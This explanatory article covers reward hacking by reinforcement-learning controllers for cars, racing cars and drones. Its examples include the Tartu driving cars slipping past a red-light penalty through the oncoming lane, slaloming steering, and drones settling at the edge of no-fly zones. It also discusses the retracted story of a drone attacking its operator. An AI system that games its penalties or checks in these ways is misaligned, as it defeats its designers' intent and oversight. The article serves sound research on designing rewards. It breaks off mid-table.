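# How learned drone and vehicle controllers game their safety penalties

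## What does it mean for a drone or car controller to game a safety penalty?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, using a numerical score. Engineers use it to produce controllers for drones and cars. A controller here is a learned rule (called a policy in the research literature) that turns what the vehicle senses into steering, braking or thrust. During training, the controller tries actions and the training program adds or subtracts points. Over many attempts, the controller shifts towards whatever brought more points, without ever being shown the right action for each moment. Designers who want a safe vehicle subtract points for unsafe events, such as a collision or running a red light, and this deduction is called a safety penalty. A controller games the penalty when it escapes the deduction without behaving as the designers intended.

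Most of this training happens in simulators, because trial and error involves far more practice and more crashes than would be safe on real roads. Most of the evidence about gaming therefore concerns simulated vehicles.

### How a score becomes behaviour

In the vocabulary of *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023), the controller receives a state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then supplies the next state and a reward, a single number that may be negative. This loop repeats until a termination rule ends the run, for example at a collision, at the goal or at a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run, and training aims only to raise the expected return.

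Designers usually count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99 and ten steps per second, a 1-point penalty ten seconds ahead counts as only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 points, in the current decision. Jaeger and Geiger note that discounting biases the solution. Practitioners accept the bias because optimising over very long horizons is hard.

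The formula that produces the rewards, penalties included, is the written reward. A recent example comes from Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained a driving controller on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia, by filling small areas of the city with 32 simulated vehicles and letting them all learn in the same traffic. Each step lasts a tenth of a second. At the full-strength settings that the team used for testing, the main terms are these:

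| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle or the road border | −(1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) |
| Crossing a traffic-light line on red | −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s² | −0.01 per step |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step |

Two further terms concern the car's position in the lane and its heading. A collision at 10 m/s (36 km/h) subtracts 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 points. A car can collect at most eight waypoints in a run, worth 2 points in total, so one such crash cancels the points for all of them.

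The collision term differs from the other terms in the sum only in its size, and some choices of weights give a crash a smaller penalty than braking. During training the Tartu team drew the weights at random for each car. Take a car with a collision weight of 0.05 and the full comfort weight of 0.01, heading at 10 m/s for a stopped vehicle. Braking at 4 m/s², the hardest setting available, takes 2.5 seconds, which is 25 steps over the comfort limit and a penalty of 0.25 points. The penalty for driving into the vehicle is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points. The crashes that Sisask and colleagues recorded fit this arithmetic. Pairs of cars with collision weights below 0.1 made up 1% of the pairs on the road and 8% of the collisions. None of this is gaming, because the team wanted a mixture of careful and careless drivers to train against. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*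 ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), made the general point with a factory machine, whose temperature affects the controller's choices only because very high temperatures have brought a penalty in the past.

A penalty also needs a trigger, the exact condition in the code that sets it off. During training in the driving simulator that *TerraZero* (2026) describes, a car counts as running a red light only if the path swept by its outline crosses the stop bar during a time step in which the light is red. A car that waits at the line and leaves on green gets no penalty.

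What happens after a penalty is triggered can matter as much as the deduction. In the Tartu set-up, a collision ends the car's run if its collision weight is 0.5 or higher, so the car loses points for the crash and any points it might have collected later. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the simulator instead stops the offending car and leaves it in the road as an obstacle for the others. Time limits need separate treatment, so Sisask and colleagues, who end every run after 20, 30 or 40 seconds, add an estimate of the points still to come. This keeps the controller from learning to treat the time limit as the end of the drive.

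### A test with two parts

Specification gaming is the general name for behaviour that exploits a gap between what designers wrote and what they wanted. Where the specification is a reward, researchers also call it reward hacking. A behaviour is gaming if it meets two conditions:

- it scores at least as well on the written reward as the behaviour that the designers intended;
- it does worse by the intent.

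Both conditions need evidence. A video of a car doing something foolish establishes only the second.

*CaRL* (2025), a paper on reward design for driving, contains a case that seems to meet both. Controllers trained on the reward of an earlier system, Roach, slow down as they approach a green light. Slowing down raises the chance of catching the next red, and a car waiting at a light receives large speed rewards once the light has turned red again (presumably because the right speed at a red light is zero). A waiting car also runs no risk of a collision, while a moving one does. *CaRL* presumes that this is why the cars slow down, but no experiment isolated the cause. The incentive is still clear, and no designer wants a car to slow down at green lights to catch the next red.

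In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition, the first by their account. They compare two reward functions: a proxy, which training maximises, and a true reward, which expresses the intent as a number. Write J for the return that a controller π can expect. The pair of functions is hackable if there are two controllers, π and π′, such that

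J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Replacing π by π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values these at 1 and 2. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, omitting only the kitchen, produces no such reversal. A proxy can therefore omit something the owner values without being hackable, but it is hard to tell by eye which omissions will make it so.

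Skalse and colleagues also proved that harmless omissions are rare. If the controller can choose its actions with any probabilities, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all controllers identically or one is constant. Other harmless pairs exist if the choice is limited to a finite list of controllers.

This theorem establishes that, among all possible controllers, there is a change for the worse that the proxy would reward, but it doesn't establish that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is conservative and that training often settles on controllers that are far from optimal. They also cite experiments by Pan and others, who wrote deliberately imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five of them.

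Unlike the formal definition, the two-part test counts a controller as gaming a penalty even if it only ties with one that behaves as intended. This matters for penalties because a car that stops at a red light and a car that steers around the line that triggers the penalty can both finish with a deduction of zero. It would be odd to say the second car isn't gaming the penalty because it gained nothing extra.

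### Failures that are not gaming

A trained controller can also drive badly for reasons other than gaming its penalty, and each needs a different fix. The Tartu study is useful here because the team tested its controllers in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with its own routes and scoring rules, then reviewed recordings of the failures by hand.

A *learning failure* is bad behaviour that also scores badly. On some tight turns in CARLA, the car stopped halfway round although it had room to finish. A stationary car reaches no waypoints and earns no points for movement, so finishing the turn would have earned more under the written reward, and the behaviour does not meet the first condition of the test. Sisask and colleagues suspect that these turns were unfamiliar to the controller, which had trained only on the streets of Tartu. If they are right, it needs training on more varied roads,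 and rewriting the penalties would change little.

A different case is behavior that the designers wanted but never wrote into the penalties. The same controllers often drove through stop signs. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as one kind of line, and because yield signs are much more common in the city, the team treated every such line as a yield line and attached no penalty to crossing it. Of the 117 stop-sign violations the team reviewed, 62% happened where there was no other vehicle that the car needed to deal with. In another 24%, the car did stop for someone, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The team also staged 63 encounters between two cars at junctions and roundabouts, then repeated them with the stop lines hidden. The yielding changed in only one encounter, which suggests that the controller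 had learned nothing about the lines.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on whose intent we consider. CARLA's rules require the car to stop at every stop sign, but the controller's designers considered it fine to roll through an empty junction, and there was no penalty to escape. The formal definition of Skalse and colleagues does not distinguish between evading a penalty and never having one (the robot that cleans only the attic also ignores rooms that nobody put in its reward). The distinction is still useful for safety penalties because it affects what the designers have to do. If the controller gets round an existing penalty, they have to find the gap, whereas if no penalty exists, they have to decide whether they want one. The dangerous 14% are harder to classify, since a controller that risks a collision also risks losing points.

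A controller can also appear to game a penalty because the evaluator measures something different from what the penalty measured. CARLA recorded many red-light violations by the Tartu cars, and Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of them. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed from green through yellow to red. The training penalty applied only if the car's outline touched the line while the light was red, but CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has passed the line but before it is fully inside the junction. These cars followed the rule they were trained on but broke CARLA's. In the other 16%, the cars gamed the penalty by going through the oncoming lane. Anyone who saw only the benchmark score, and not the recordings, would have overestimated the gaming about sixfold.

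*TerraZero* avoids that mismatch by using the same check for the penalty and the evaluation metric. But a controller that finds a way to evade the check will also get a clean evaluation.

### From the bicycle to DeepMind's list

Controllers behaved this way before the behaviour had a name. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Their first experiments gave points for riding towards the goal but deducted none for riding away from it. The controller rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around the starting point, earning the same points again on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to bonuses that are not differences in a potential, which is a value assigned to each state.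 When bonuses are differences in a potential, moving away from the goal loses the points gained by moving closer. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes a similar case in a boat-racing game, where the boat circled in a lagoon and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets instead of finishing the course.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers at DeepMind had collected about 60 examples by 2020. In one, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its underside without stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blamed the specification and not the learning algorithm, which had done its job. A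 better algorithm may therefore find a loophole that a weaker one missed. Better training should make learning failures rarer, but there is no similar reason to expect it to reduce gaming.

### Why penalties are especially exposed

Unlike a reward for reaching a goal, a penalty only discourages one event and doesn't specify what the controller should do instead. A car incurs no deductions whether it drives well, stands still, or drives unsafely without triggering the penalty. A drone can likewise avoid hitting trees by hovering in place.

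Sometimes this does no harm. Randløv's controller learned to balance a bicycle from only a penalty for falling over, after about 500 falls on average. The penalty was enough because balancing is almost the only way to keep a moving bicycle from falling, so a controller that avoided falls also did what the designers wanted.

When a vehicle is supposed to get somewhere, its controller can avoid a penalty without making progress. *Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's account of training a small real robot to steer by camera, reports that the robot first learned to drive in tight circles. A separate control loop held its speed fixed, so it couldn't stand still, but with enough space it could have circled forever. The builder called this behavior correct given the problem statement, then added another penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight.

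Designers keep using penalties partly because unsafe events are much easier to define in code than good driving. Checking whether a car's outline touches a red line takes only simple geometry. But Sisask and colleagues report that they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, which most human drivers can judge at a glance.

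## How have controllers slipped past penalties without doing what was wanted?

Some of the Tartu cars got past red lights without a penalty by driving round the line that triggered it. This is a clear case of gaming because Sisask and colleagues published the penalty's formula, watched recordings of the violations and estimated how many used the loophole. Small racing cars are a less certain case. They learned to jerk the steering from side to side, perhaps because this had no drawback in their simulators. A widely shared story about a US Air Force drone attacking its operator describes an experiment that never took place.

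### Driving round a red light

The map of Tartu contains 436 km of lanes. For each training run, the simulator picks a 200-metre square for the 32 vehicles, which range in size from a bicycle to a bus. The waypoints on each route are about five seconds apart. Up to 48 stationary vehicles stand near the roadside, and pedestrians cross on fixed paths. The simulator switches all the traffic lights off in half the runs. In the other half, each light starts in a random state and changes at random intervals of half a second to ten seconds.

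The team trained two neural networks as controllers. Both receive the positions of nearby vehicles, road edges and lines, the colour of each traffic light and the weights of the car's own penalties. The first, a Deep Sets model, condenses each kind of input into a short summary and passes the summaries through a network with memory of earlier moments. The second, a Transformer, compares every item with every other and has no such memory. Each has around 600,000 adjustable parameters and trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. The Deep Sets model trained on 630 years of driving in that time, and the Transformer on 57.

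Traffic lights on this map are coloured lines that mark where a car must stop. Each line spans only the lane entering the junction, so a car can run a red light by moving into the oncoming lane just before the junction and driving past the end of the line. Its outline never touches the red line, so the simulator deducts nothing for the light.

This manoeuvre counts as gaming only if it scores at least as well as waiting for green, as the designers wanted. Sisask and colleagues do not compare the two scores, but their reward formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the light will stay red for five more seconds and the car has four waypoints ahead at five-second intervals. At the moment of decision, those waypoints are worth 0.33 points if the car drives on and 0.20 if it waits first, so waiting lowers the score by 0.13 points.

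Driving round the line may have a cost too. One term in the written reward deducts points from a car that faces against the direction of its lane, and the weight of this term varied from car to car. If the simulator judges a car in the oncoming lane by that lane's direction, the options compare like this:

| Choice at the red light | Cost in points |
|---|---|
| Wait five seconds | 0.13 |
| Cross the red line, at the full penalty | 1 |
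| Two seconds in the oncoming lane, heading weight 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Two seconds in the oncoming lane, heading weight 0.025 | 0.50 |

Half of the cars in training had a heading weight of 0.0025 or less. For them, driving round the line scored better than waiting if the way was clear. (A crash at 10 m/s loses 2 points at full weight, so a 4% chance of one would cancel the advantage.) Driving round the line was less favourable for the cars in the CARLA tests, where the team set every weight to its maximum. Those cars may have faced the wrong way only very briefly, or they may have kept a habit that had improved their scores under the lower weights.

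It is unclear how the controller found the loophole. One plausible explanation is that cars already had reason to enter the oncoming lane, to pass the many stationary vehicles along the roads. A car doing this near a red light would have escaped the penalty by accident, and training reinforces whatever led to a better score.

The team inspected 110 red-light violations by the Transformer in CARLA. In 18 of them (about 16%), the Transformer used the oncoming lane. If the 110 are a random sample, the true share of gaming could be anywhere between about 9% and 23% from sampling error alone.

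### The proposed fix and the Gigaflow puzzle

Sisask and colleagues propose adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, so that using the oncoming lane no longer helps. They list this as future work and report no test of it.

If the new trigger penalised every car inside a junction on red, it would also penalise a car that crossed the line on green and was still in the junction when the light changed. That would give the controller a reason to hesitate at green lights, which can last as little as half a second in this simulator. The code could instead check the light only as a car enters the junction, but it would then have to detect entry across the full width of the road.

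Increasing the existing penalty would not close the loophole, because the penalty applies only when the code registers a violation. The same is true of the harsher consequence in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, where the simulator brings the offending car to a complete stop.

The Tartu results are also hard to reconcile with those of Gigaflow, the 2025 system that the team set out to reproduce. Gigaflow also used self-play, in which copies of one controller learn in traffic with each other. According to Sisask and colleagues, it modelled traffic lights and the red-light penalty in a very similar way. Yet Gigaflow ran very few red lights, with a red-light violation figure of 0.01 on the CARLA Leaderboard routes, compared with 2.20 for the Tartu Transformer.

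CARLA's stricter definition of a red-light violation can't explain the gap between the Tartu cars and Gigaflow's, because it applied to both. Even counting only the 16% of violations that used the loophole, the Tartu cars' figure would be about 0.35, or 35 times Gigaflow's.

There are at least three possible explanations:

- **The maps.** Gigaflow trained on CARLA's own maps, so its cars knew the kind of junction on which the benchmark tested them. The stop lines on those maps may also have been harder to drive round.
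- **The scale.** Gigaflow's network has around 6 million parameters, ten times as many as either Tartu model. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark study of how driving controllers cope with unfamiliar traffic, gives its training as ten days and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. At an average of 36 km/h, that distance would take about 5,000 years.
- **The reward.** Gigaflow's penalties may have differed from those in Tartu after all. Sisask and colleagues found conflicting claims in the Gigaflow paper about its reward at stop lines and are not fully sure what it was.

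Scale would be the most surprising explanation, because more training should make a controller better at finding loopholes. There is a little evidence against it, since larger networks were hardly more capable than small ones in the Tartu team's preliminary experiments, but the team did not report red-light gaming separately. A direct test would be to train the Tartu controller on CARLA's maps with the penalty unchanged and count the crossings through the oncoming lane. If the crossings disappeared, the maps would be the likely cause.

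### Failures that involved no loophole

Sisask and colleagues label only the red-light loophole as reward hacking, although their controllers failed in many other ways. On the Leaderboard routes, the Transformer completed 84% of the distance on average and scored 29 out of 100 for its driving, while Gigaflow completed 97% and scored 93. Across all the CARLA tests, the car left the planned route in 45% of runs and became stuck in 17%.

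The 117 stop-sign violations belong with these failures because the team had written no penalty for running a stop sign. Two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with other vehicles in CARLA happened because it did not give way at a four-way stop.

The written reward also had no term for giving way to pedestrians, so the car was not evading a penalty when it failed to yield. The team staged 64 scenes in which a pedestrian waited at a crosswalk, and the car stopped in 39% of them. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove over the crosswalk in front of the pedestrian in the remaining 15%. Many human drivers would disapprove of most of this behavior.

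Waymax, a second benchmark, starts from traffic scenes that Waymo recorded on real roads. The Tartu controller drove one vehicle, and a standard car-following rule known as IDM drove the others. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 56 failures and grouped them by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A vehicle appears in front of the car or inside it, and they collide | 20% |
| The car drives too close to the road edge and hits it | 18% |
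| The car turns away from the edge too sharply and its rear hits it | 14% |
| A vehicle ahead or from the side brakes, and the car hits it | 14% |
| The car leaves too little room when passing another vehicle | 13% |
| The car enters another vehicle's lane, and that vehicle hits it | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

Contact with the road edge accounts for 32% of the failures. It is unsafe, but it doesn't look like gaming, because the written reward also penalizes it, deducting at least 1 point at full weight. The same applies to the collisions, and a car that starts a run with another vehicle on top of it can do little to avoid crashing.

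Unfamiliar traffic explains some of these failures better than a flaw in the penalties does. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a controller trained by self-play caused almost no collisions when copies of itself drove the other cars. It caused more when IDM drove them, presumably because the copies make room for each other in ways that IDM does not. The gap remained after 100 billion training steps. Sisask and colleagues similarly say that their own controllers rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

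### Steering that costs nothing in a simulator

A controller can also exploit the simulated physics, even when every penalty works as written. In early experiments in Tartu, cars took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could manage. The team then limited the grip of the tyres, with a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 for each car. On a curve with a radius of 20 metres, a car with a coefficient of 0.7 can hold at most

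√(0.7 × 9.81 × 20) ≈ 11.7 m/s,

or 42 km/h. If it enters the curve any faster, it runs wide of the path that the controller chose, and taking curves at impossible speeds stops being useful.

Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, describe a subtler case. They trained a controller in simulation to race a one-tenth-scale car. In a simulator that advances in small time steps, the front wheels can go from full left in one step to full right in the next. A real car can't do this because the steering motor needs time to turn the wheels, the car's weight shifts from side to side and the tyres scrub against the ground. If the simulator leaves these effects out, the reversal has no drawback, so a controller can learn to steer this way, which makes a real car slalom.

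The team's remedy was a small penalty with a very specific trigger. Steering commands run from −1 (full lock one way) to +1 (full lock the other way). The penalty applies if

(current command) × (previous command) = −1,

which is true only if the controller goes from one extreme to the other in a single step. It subtracts 2 points, while a step at full throttle earns 5. With one training algorithm, PPO, the controller stopped making these reversals within the first 50,000 of 20 million training steps. With another, SAC, it took almost 6 million. On real hardware, the PPO controller took a right-angled corner at 1, 3 and 5 m/s without oscillating. It also lapped three small indoor tracks about 12% faster than a human driver.

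The published formulas also leave a gap. They cap the steering angle at 0.36 radians, so a command of 0.5 already turns the wheels to full lock. A controller could alternate between +0.5 and −0.5, swinging the wheels all the way across at every step. The product of the two commands would be −0.25, so no penalty would apply. The real car drove smoothly, so either the controller never learned to do this in training or the actual code differs from the formulas.

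It is unclear whether the slaloming exploited the simulator. Sivashangaran and colleagues argue that if slaloming made the car faster, penalizing it would slow the simulated laps, and they say that it does not. Slaloming and smooth steering would then score equally on the written reward. Slaloming would still meet the first condition for gaming, because a tie is enough, but the car isn't escaping a safety penalty. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. All three versions of the reward that the team compared include the steering penalty, so there is no lap time without it, and the hardware tests used only the finished controller.

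The rest of the evidence comes from earlier work by others. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same penalty and cites two earlier studies for the claim that, without it, controllers slalom on hardware. Both studies report erratic steering, but neither attributes it to instantaneous steering in the simulator.

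In *Latent Imagination Facilitates Zero-Shot Transfer in Autonomous Racing* (Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues, 2021), the controllers often switched between extreme steering commands, which engineers call bang-bang control. In some control problems the fastest solution uses only the extremes, and Brunnbauer and colleagues considered such behaviour normal for acceleration but counterproductive for steering. They added a penalty for large commands and for sudden changes between commands. The steering became smoother, but the car performed no better. This gives some support to the view that extreme steering had no benefit in simulation, although it does little to explain why the controllers learned it. On the real car, the team also filtered the steering commands to protect the motor, which would have hidden some of the effect.

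The second study, *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Architectures for Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht, 2023), points to a different cause. It tested three kinds of controller in simulation and on a real one-tenth-scale car. The first steered directly from laser distance measurements. The second followed a planned racing line and needed its position on the track as an input, and the third combined both kinds of information. In simulation, the laser-only controller slalomed the most and the line-follower the least, but on the real car the order was reversed. The line-follower swerved so badly that it crashed whenever the speed limit was 3 m/s or higher, while the laser-only controller could complete the course at 5 m/s.

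This is hard to explain if the controllers simply carried slaloming over from the simulator, because the one that slalomed most there should then have slalomed most on the real car. Evans and colleagues suspected that the real car received its position too late, so they delayed the position signal in simulation. The average curvature of the line-follower's path rose from 0.2 to 0.55 radians per metre at a delay of 240 milliseconds, and at 320 milliseconds the line-follower could no longer finish a lap. The laser-only controller, which does not use the position signal, was unaffected.

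Evans and colleagues describe one behaviour, drifting, as exploiting the simulator. Controllers rewarded for speed along the track and penalised for distance from the centre line learned to slide round parts of the course. They set fast lap times, but one of the three designs completed only about 8% of its laps and another about 25%. With so many crashes, it isn't clear that drifting scored better than careful driving would have, and it may be partly a learning failure.

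It is well established that controllers trained in simulation can slalom on small real cars. It is plausible that they do this because steering reversals have no downside in the simulator, but delay is a competing explanation, and a direct experiment supports it. A team could test the two explanations by training one controller with a realistic steering delay in the simulator and another without it, then running both on the same car.

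### Has anyone seen gaming outside simulation?

If the explanation by Sivashangaran and colleagues is right, the slaloming cars' gaming began in a simulator and carried over to real hardware. The hobbyist's robot that learned to drive in tight circles is another example of gaming by a physical machine. In both cases the machine was small and the stakes were low.

The red-light loophole has appeared only in simulation. Sisask and colleagues eventually want to run their controller on a real vehicle in Tartu, but they say it still collides and leaves the road too often. Even full-size autonomous racing may offer little opportunity to observe gaming. According to Sivashangaran and colleagues, teams in competitions such as the Indy Autonomous Challenge commonly use conventional planning software, which follows a precomputed line and doesn't learn from a reward by trial and error.

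One well-known case involving an aircraft did not happen. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which an AI-enabled drone attacked the operator who could call off its strikes. He said that after further training to prevent this, the drone attacked the communication towers that carried the operator's orders. The talk set off what DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) calls a media frenzy.

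Hamilton soon corrected himself. In a notice of 2 June, included in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the society said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment. PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* and South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* also report the correction.

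Hamilton's story was a thought experiment with no actual controller, written reward or training run, so neither condition for gaming can be checked. It is easy to believe because its second half follows a familiar pattern, in which the designers penalise one route and the controller takes another. The story also assumes a lot about the simulator, since a controller can learn to avoid a penalty only through actions the simulator allows. The Tartu cars could use the oncoming lane because the simulated roads had one. For a drone to learn what Hamilton described, someone would have had to build a simulation in which it could attack its own operator and towers, and stop the orders from arriving by doing so.

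## Why do controllers settle at the edge of a forbidden zone?

A controller can end up closer to danger than its designers wanted without exploiting a loophole. This tends to happen when the controller earns more points near a forbidden zone and the penalty starts only at the zone's boundary. Just outside the boundary, it earns nearly all the available points and loses almost none to the penalty, so training moves it there.

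For example, a drone might have to film a building that stands 10 m inside a restricted zone. Each second it earns 10 points, minus 0.1 for every metre between it and the building. It loses C points for each second it spends inside the zone. The designers wanted it to hover 30 m outside the boundary, but they didn't write that distance into the reward.

In still air, the drone earns 6 points per second when it is 30 m outside the boundary, which is 40 m from the building. Each metre closer to the building adds 0.1 points per second, so the drone earns 9 at the boundary. If it carries on to the building, it earns 10 − C, where C is the penalty for being inside the forbidden zone. For any C above 1, the best position is at the boundary, whether the penalty is 2 or a million.

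### How much margin the wind adds

Now suppose that wind pushes the drone towards and away from the zone, so that its position varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 m. A drone that aimed for the boundary would spend half its time inside. It does better with a margin, m, between its average position and the boundary:

expected points per second = 9 − 0.1m − C × Φ(−m/2)

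Here Φ(−m/2) is the share of time for which the wind carries the drone over the line. Moving out by a metre loses 0.1 points, whatever the wind does. It also lowers the expected penalty, at a rate that depends on the height of the bell curve, φ. The best margin is the one at which the two effects are equal:

0.1 = (C/2) × φ(m/2), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π)

Solving for m gives

m = 2 × √(2 ln(C/0.501)).

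| Penalty per second inside, C | Best margin | Time inside | Points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 m | 0.7% | 8.44 |
| 100 | 6.5 m | 0.06% | 8.29 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 m | 0.005% | 8.17 |

All three drones meet both conditions for gaming because they earn more than the 6 points per second available at 30 m and hover at least 22 m too close.

Because of the bell curve, the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of the penalty, C, so making C a hundred times larger adds only about 3 m. At C = 100, the drone settles at 6.5 m. If it moved one metre farther out, it would lose 0.1 points per second and save only 0.05 in penalties. If it moved one metre closer, it would gain 0.1 but lose 0.24 to penalties. A 30 m margin would require a C of about 4 × 10⁴⁸.

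Real gusts may not follow a bell curve. If large gusts were more common, as in a double-exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the three margins would be 5.0, 8.3 and 11.6 m. Raising the penalty would then widen the margin more, but a 30 m margin would still require a C of about 460 million.

The margin also depends on the wind in the simulator. If the standard deviation there were only 1 m, the best margin at C = 100 would be 3.5 m. A drone trained in that simulator and then flown in the stronger wind would spend about 4% of its time in the zone, roughly 70 times as much as one trained in the stronger wind.

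### Other penalty shapes

The charge in this example is a flat one per second, starting at the line. Other shapes lead to different behaviour:

| Penalty | Where the drone scores best |
|---|---|
| 100 points per second inside | 6.5 m outside |
| 10 points per second for each metre of depth inside | 4.7 m outside |
| Ramp from 30 m out, rising by 0.2 points per second for each metre | About 30 m outside |
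| Ramp from 30 m out, rising by 0.05 points per second for each metre | At the building |
| 100 points once, on entry | At the building, unless the flight is short |

A ramp penalty starts deducting points before the drone reaches the boundary, and its effect depends on how steeply it rises. At 0.2 points per metre, the drone loses twice as much as it gains from each metre past the start of the ramp, so it stays near 30 m. This ramp reaches only 6 points per second at the boundary, yet it keeps the drone much farther away than a flat penalty of 1,000 does. At 0.05 points per metre, the drone gains more than it loses all the way to the building. Designers who use a ramp therefore need to know how many points the drone gains for each metre of approach.

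The shape of the ramp also affects where the drone stops. If the deduction rises with the square of the distance past the 30 m line, and again reaches 6 points at the boundary, the drone stops about 22.5 m from the boundary, because the deduction over the first few metres is too small to discourage it.

If the penalty applies only at the moment of entry, the drone can score more by entering the zone and staying there. Hovering at the building earns about 1.5 points per second more than hovering 6.5 m outside, so the drone recovers a 100-point penalty in a little over a minute. The worst place to hover is near the boundary, where wind could trigger the penalty repeatedly.

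A penalty for each second spent in the zone discourages long stays, but it also favours speed. A drone that cuts across a corner of the zone at 20 m/s receives half the penalty of one that takes the same path at 10 m/s. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes a penalty that avoids this problem by multiplying the time a car spends off the course by the car's speed, which makes the penalty proportional to the distance covered there.

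Penalties that start at the boundary of a forbidden zone are still common. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, applies a fixed penalty for leaving the permitted region and, for some hazards, a penalty that grows as the controller moves deeper inside.

### What trained drones and cars have done

No published experiment appears to show a trained drone hovering at the edge of a restricted zone. The reasons to expect this behavior are the calculation above and evidence from related tasks, most of it from simulation.

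The closest example of a controller settling at the edge of a forbidden zone is in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025), which simulates an aircraft crossing a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles with a circular no-fly zone of 5 nautical miles' radius in the middle. If the aircraft enters the zone, it loses 200 points and the run ends. The researchers describe the task as keeping a minimum distance from the zone, but no term in their reward depends on that distance. In the one flight they present, the aircraft passes near the boundary without crossing it.

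This is weak evidence that controllers settle at the edge of a forbidden zone. Mehmeti and colleagues do not report how close the aircraft came to the zone, and their reward does little to encourage staying close, since a wider detour does not reduce it as long as the aircraft keeps approaching its target.

Other drone rewards do take distance into account. The no-fly-zone penalty in *Heterogeneous Services in Multi-UAV Networks with No-Fly Zone and User Mobility* (2026) depends on distance to the zone's boundary. *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace* (2025) uses a safe-distance threshold at the outer edge of the flight area. But how far a trained drone stays from these boundaries can't be determined from the formulas alone.

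In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a controller trained with a 1-point collision penalty, five times the default, cleared pillars with a radius of 30 mm by 5.5 mm. It had no safe successes when the radius was 45 mm or more, as expected for a path only 35.5 mm from the pillar's centre. The result comes from two training runs at one penalty size, so it doesn't test how the margin changes with the penalty.

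The second study, *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), concerns cars in a racing game. Without a wall penalty, the cars took sharp curves without braking and ground along the walls. A fixed penalty for contact either had no effect or made them brake and stand still, depending on its size, so it did not produce a sensible margin either. The researchers then made the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, so that a car lost far more reward for a fast scrape than for a slow one.

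In the Tartu study, Sisask and colleagues compared how often cars hit the road border at different penalty weights. Cars with very low weights hit it more often, but above a weight of 0.25 a larger penalty made no difference. They suggest that a car gains little from hitting the border unless the weight is very low.

This doesn't quite fit the drone calculation, in which a penalty four times as large would cut the time over the line to about a quarter, even though the margin would hardly change. The remaining hits may therefore have been mistakes, like the same cars' rear-end clips in Waymax, rather than risks worth taking for the points. If the controller couldn't foresee these hits, a larger penalty would do little to prevent them.

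There is better evidence that penalties work when they start before the boundary. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated drones to fly through gates as fast as possible. All versions had a penalty for hitting a gate. Some also had a graded penalty for approaching the gate off-centre, which switched on within 2.5 or 5 m. The team measured the safety margin at successful crossings and counted crashes on 1,000 tracks with displaced gates:

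| Graded penalty starts | Average safety margin | Tracks with a crash | Lap time on the standard track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.67 m | 2.5% | 8.32 s |
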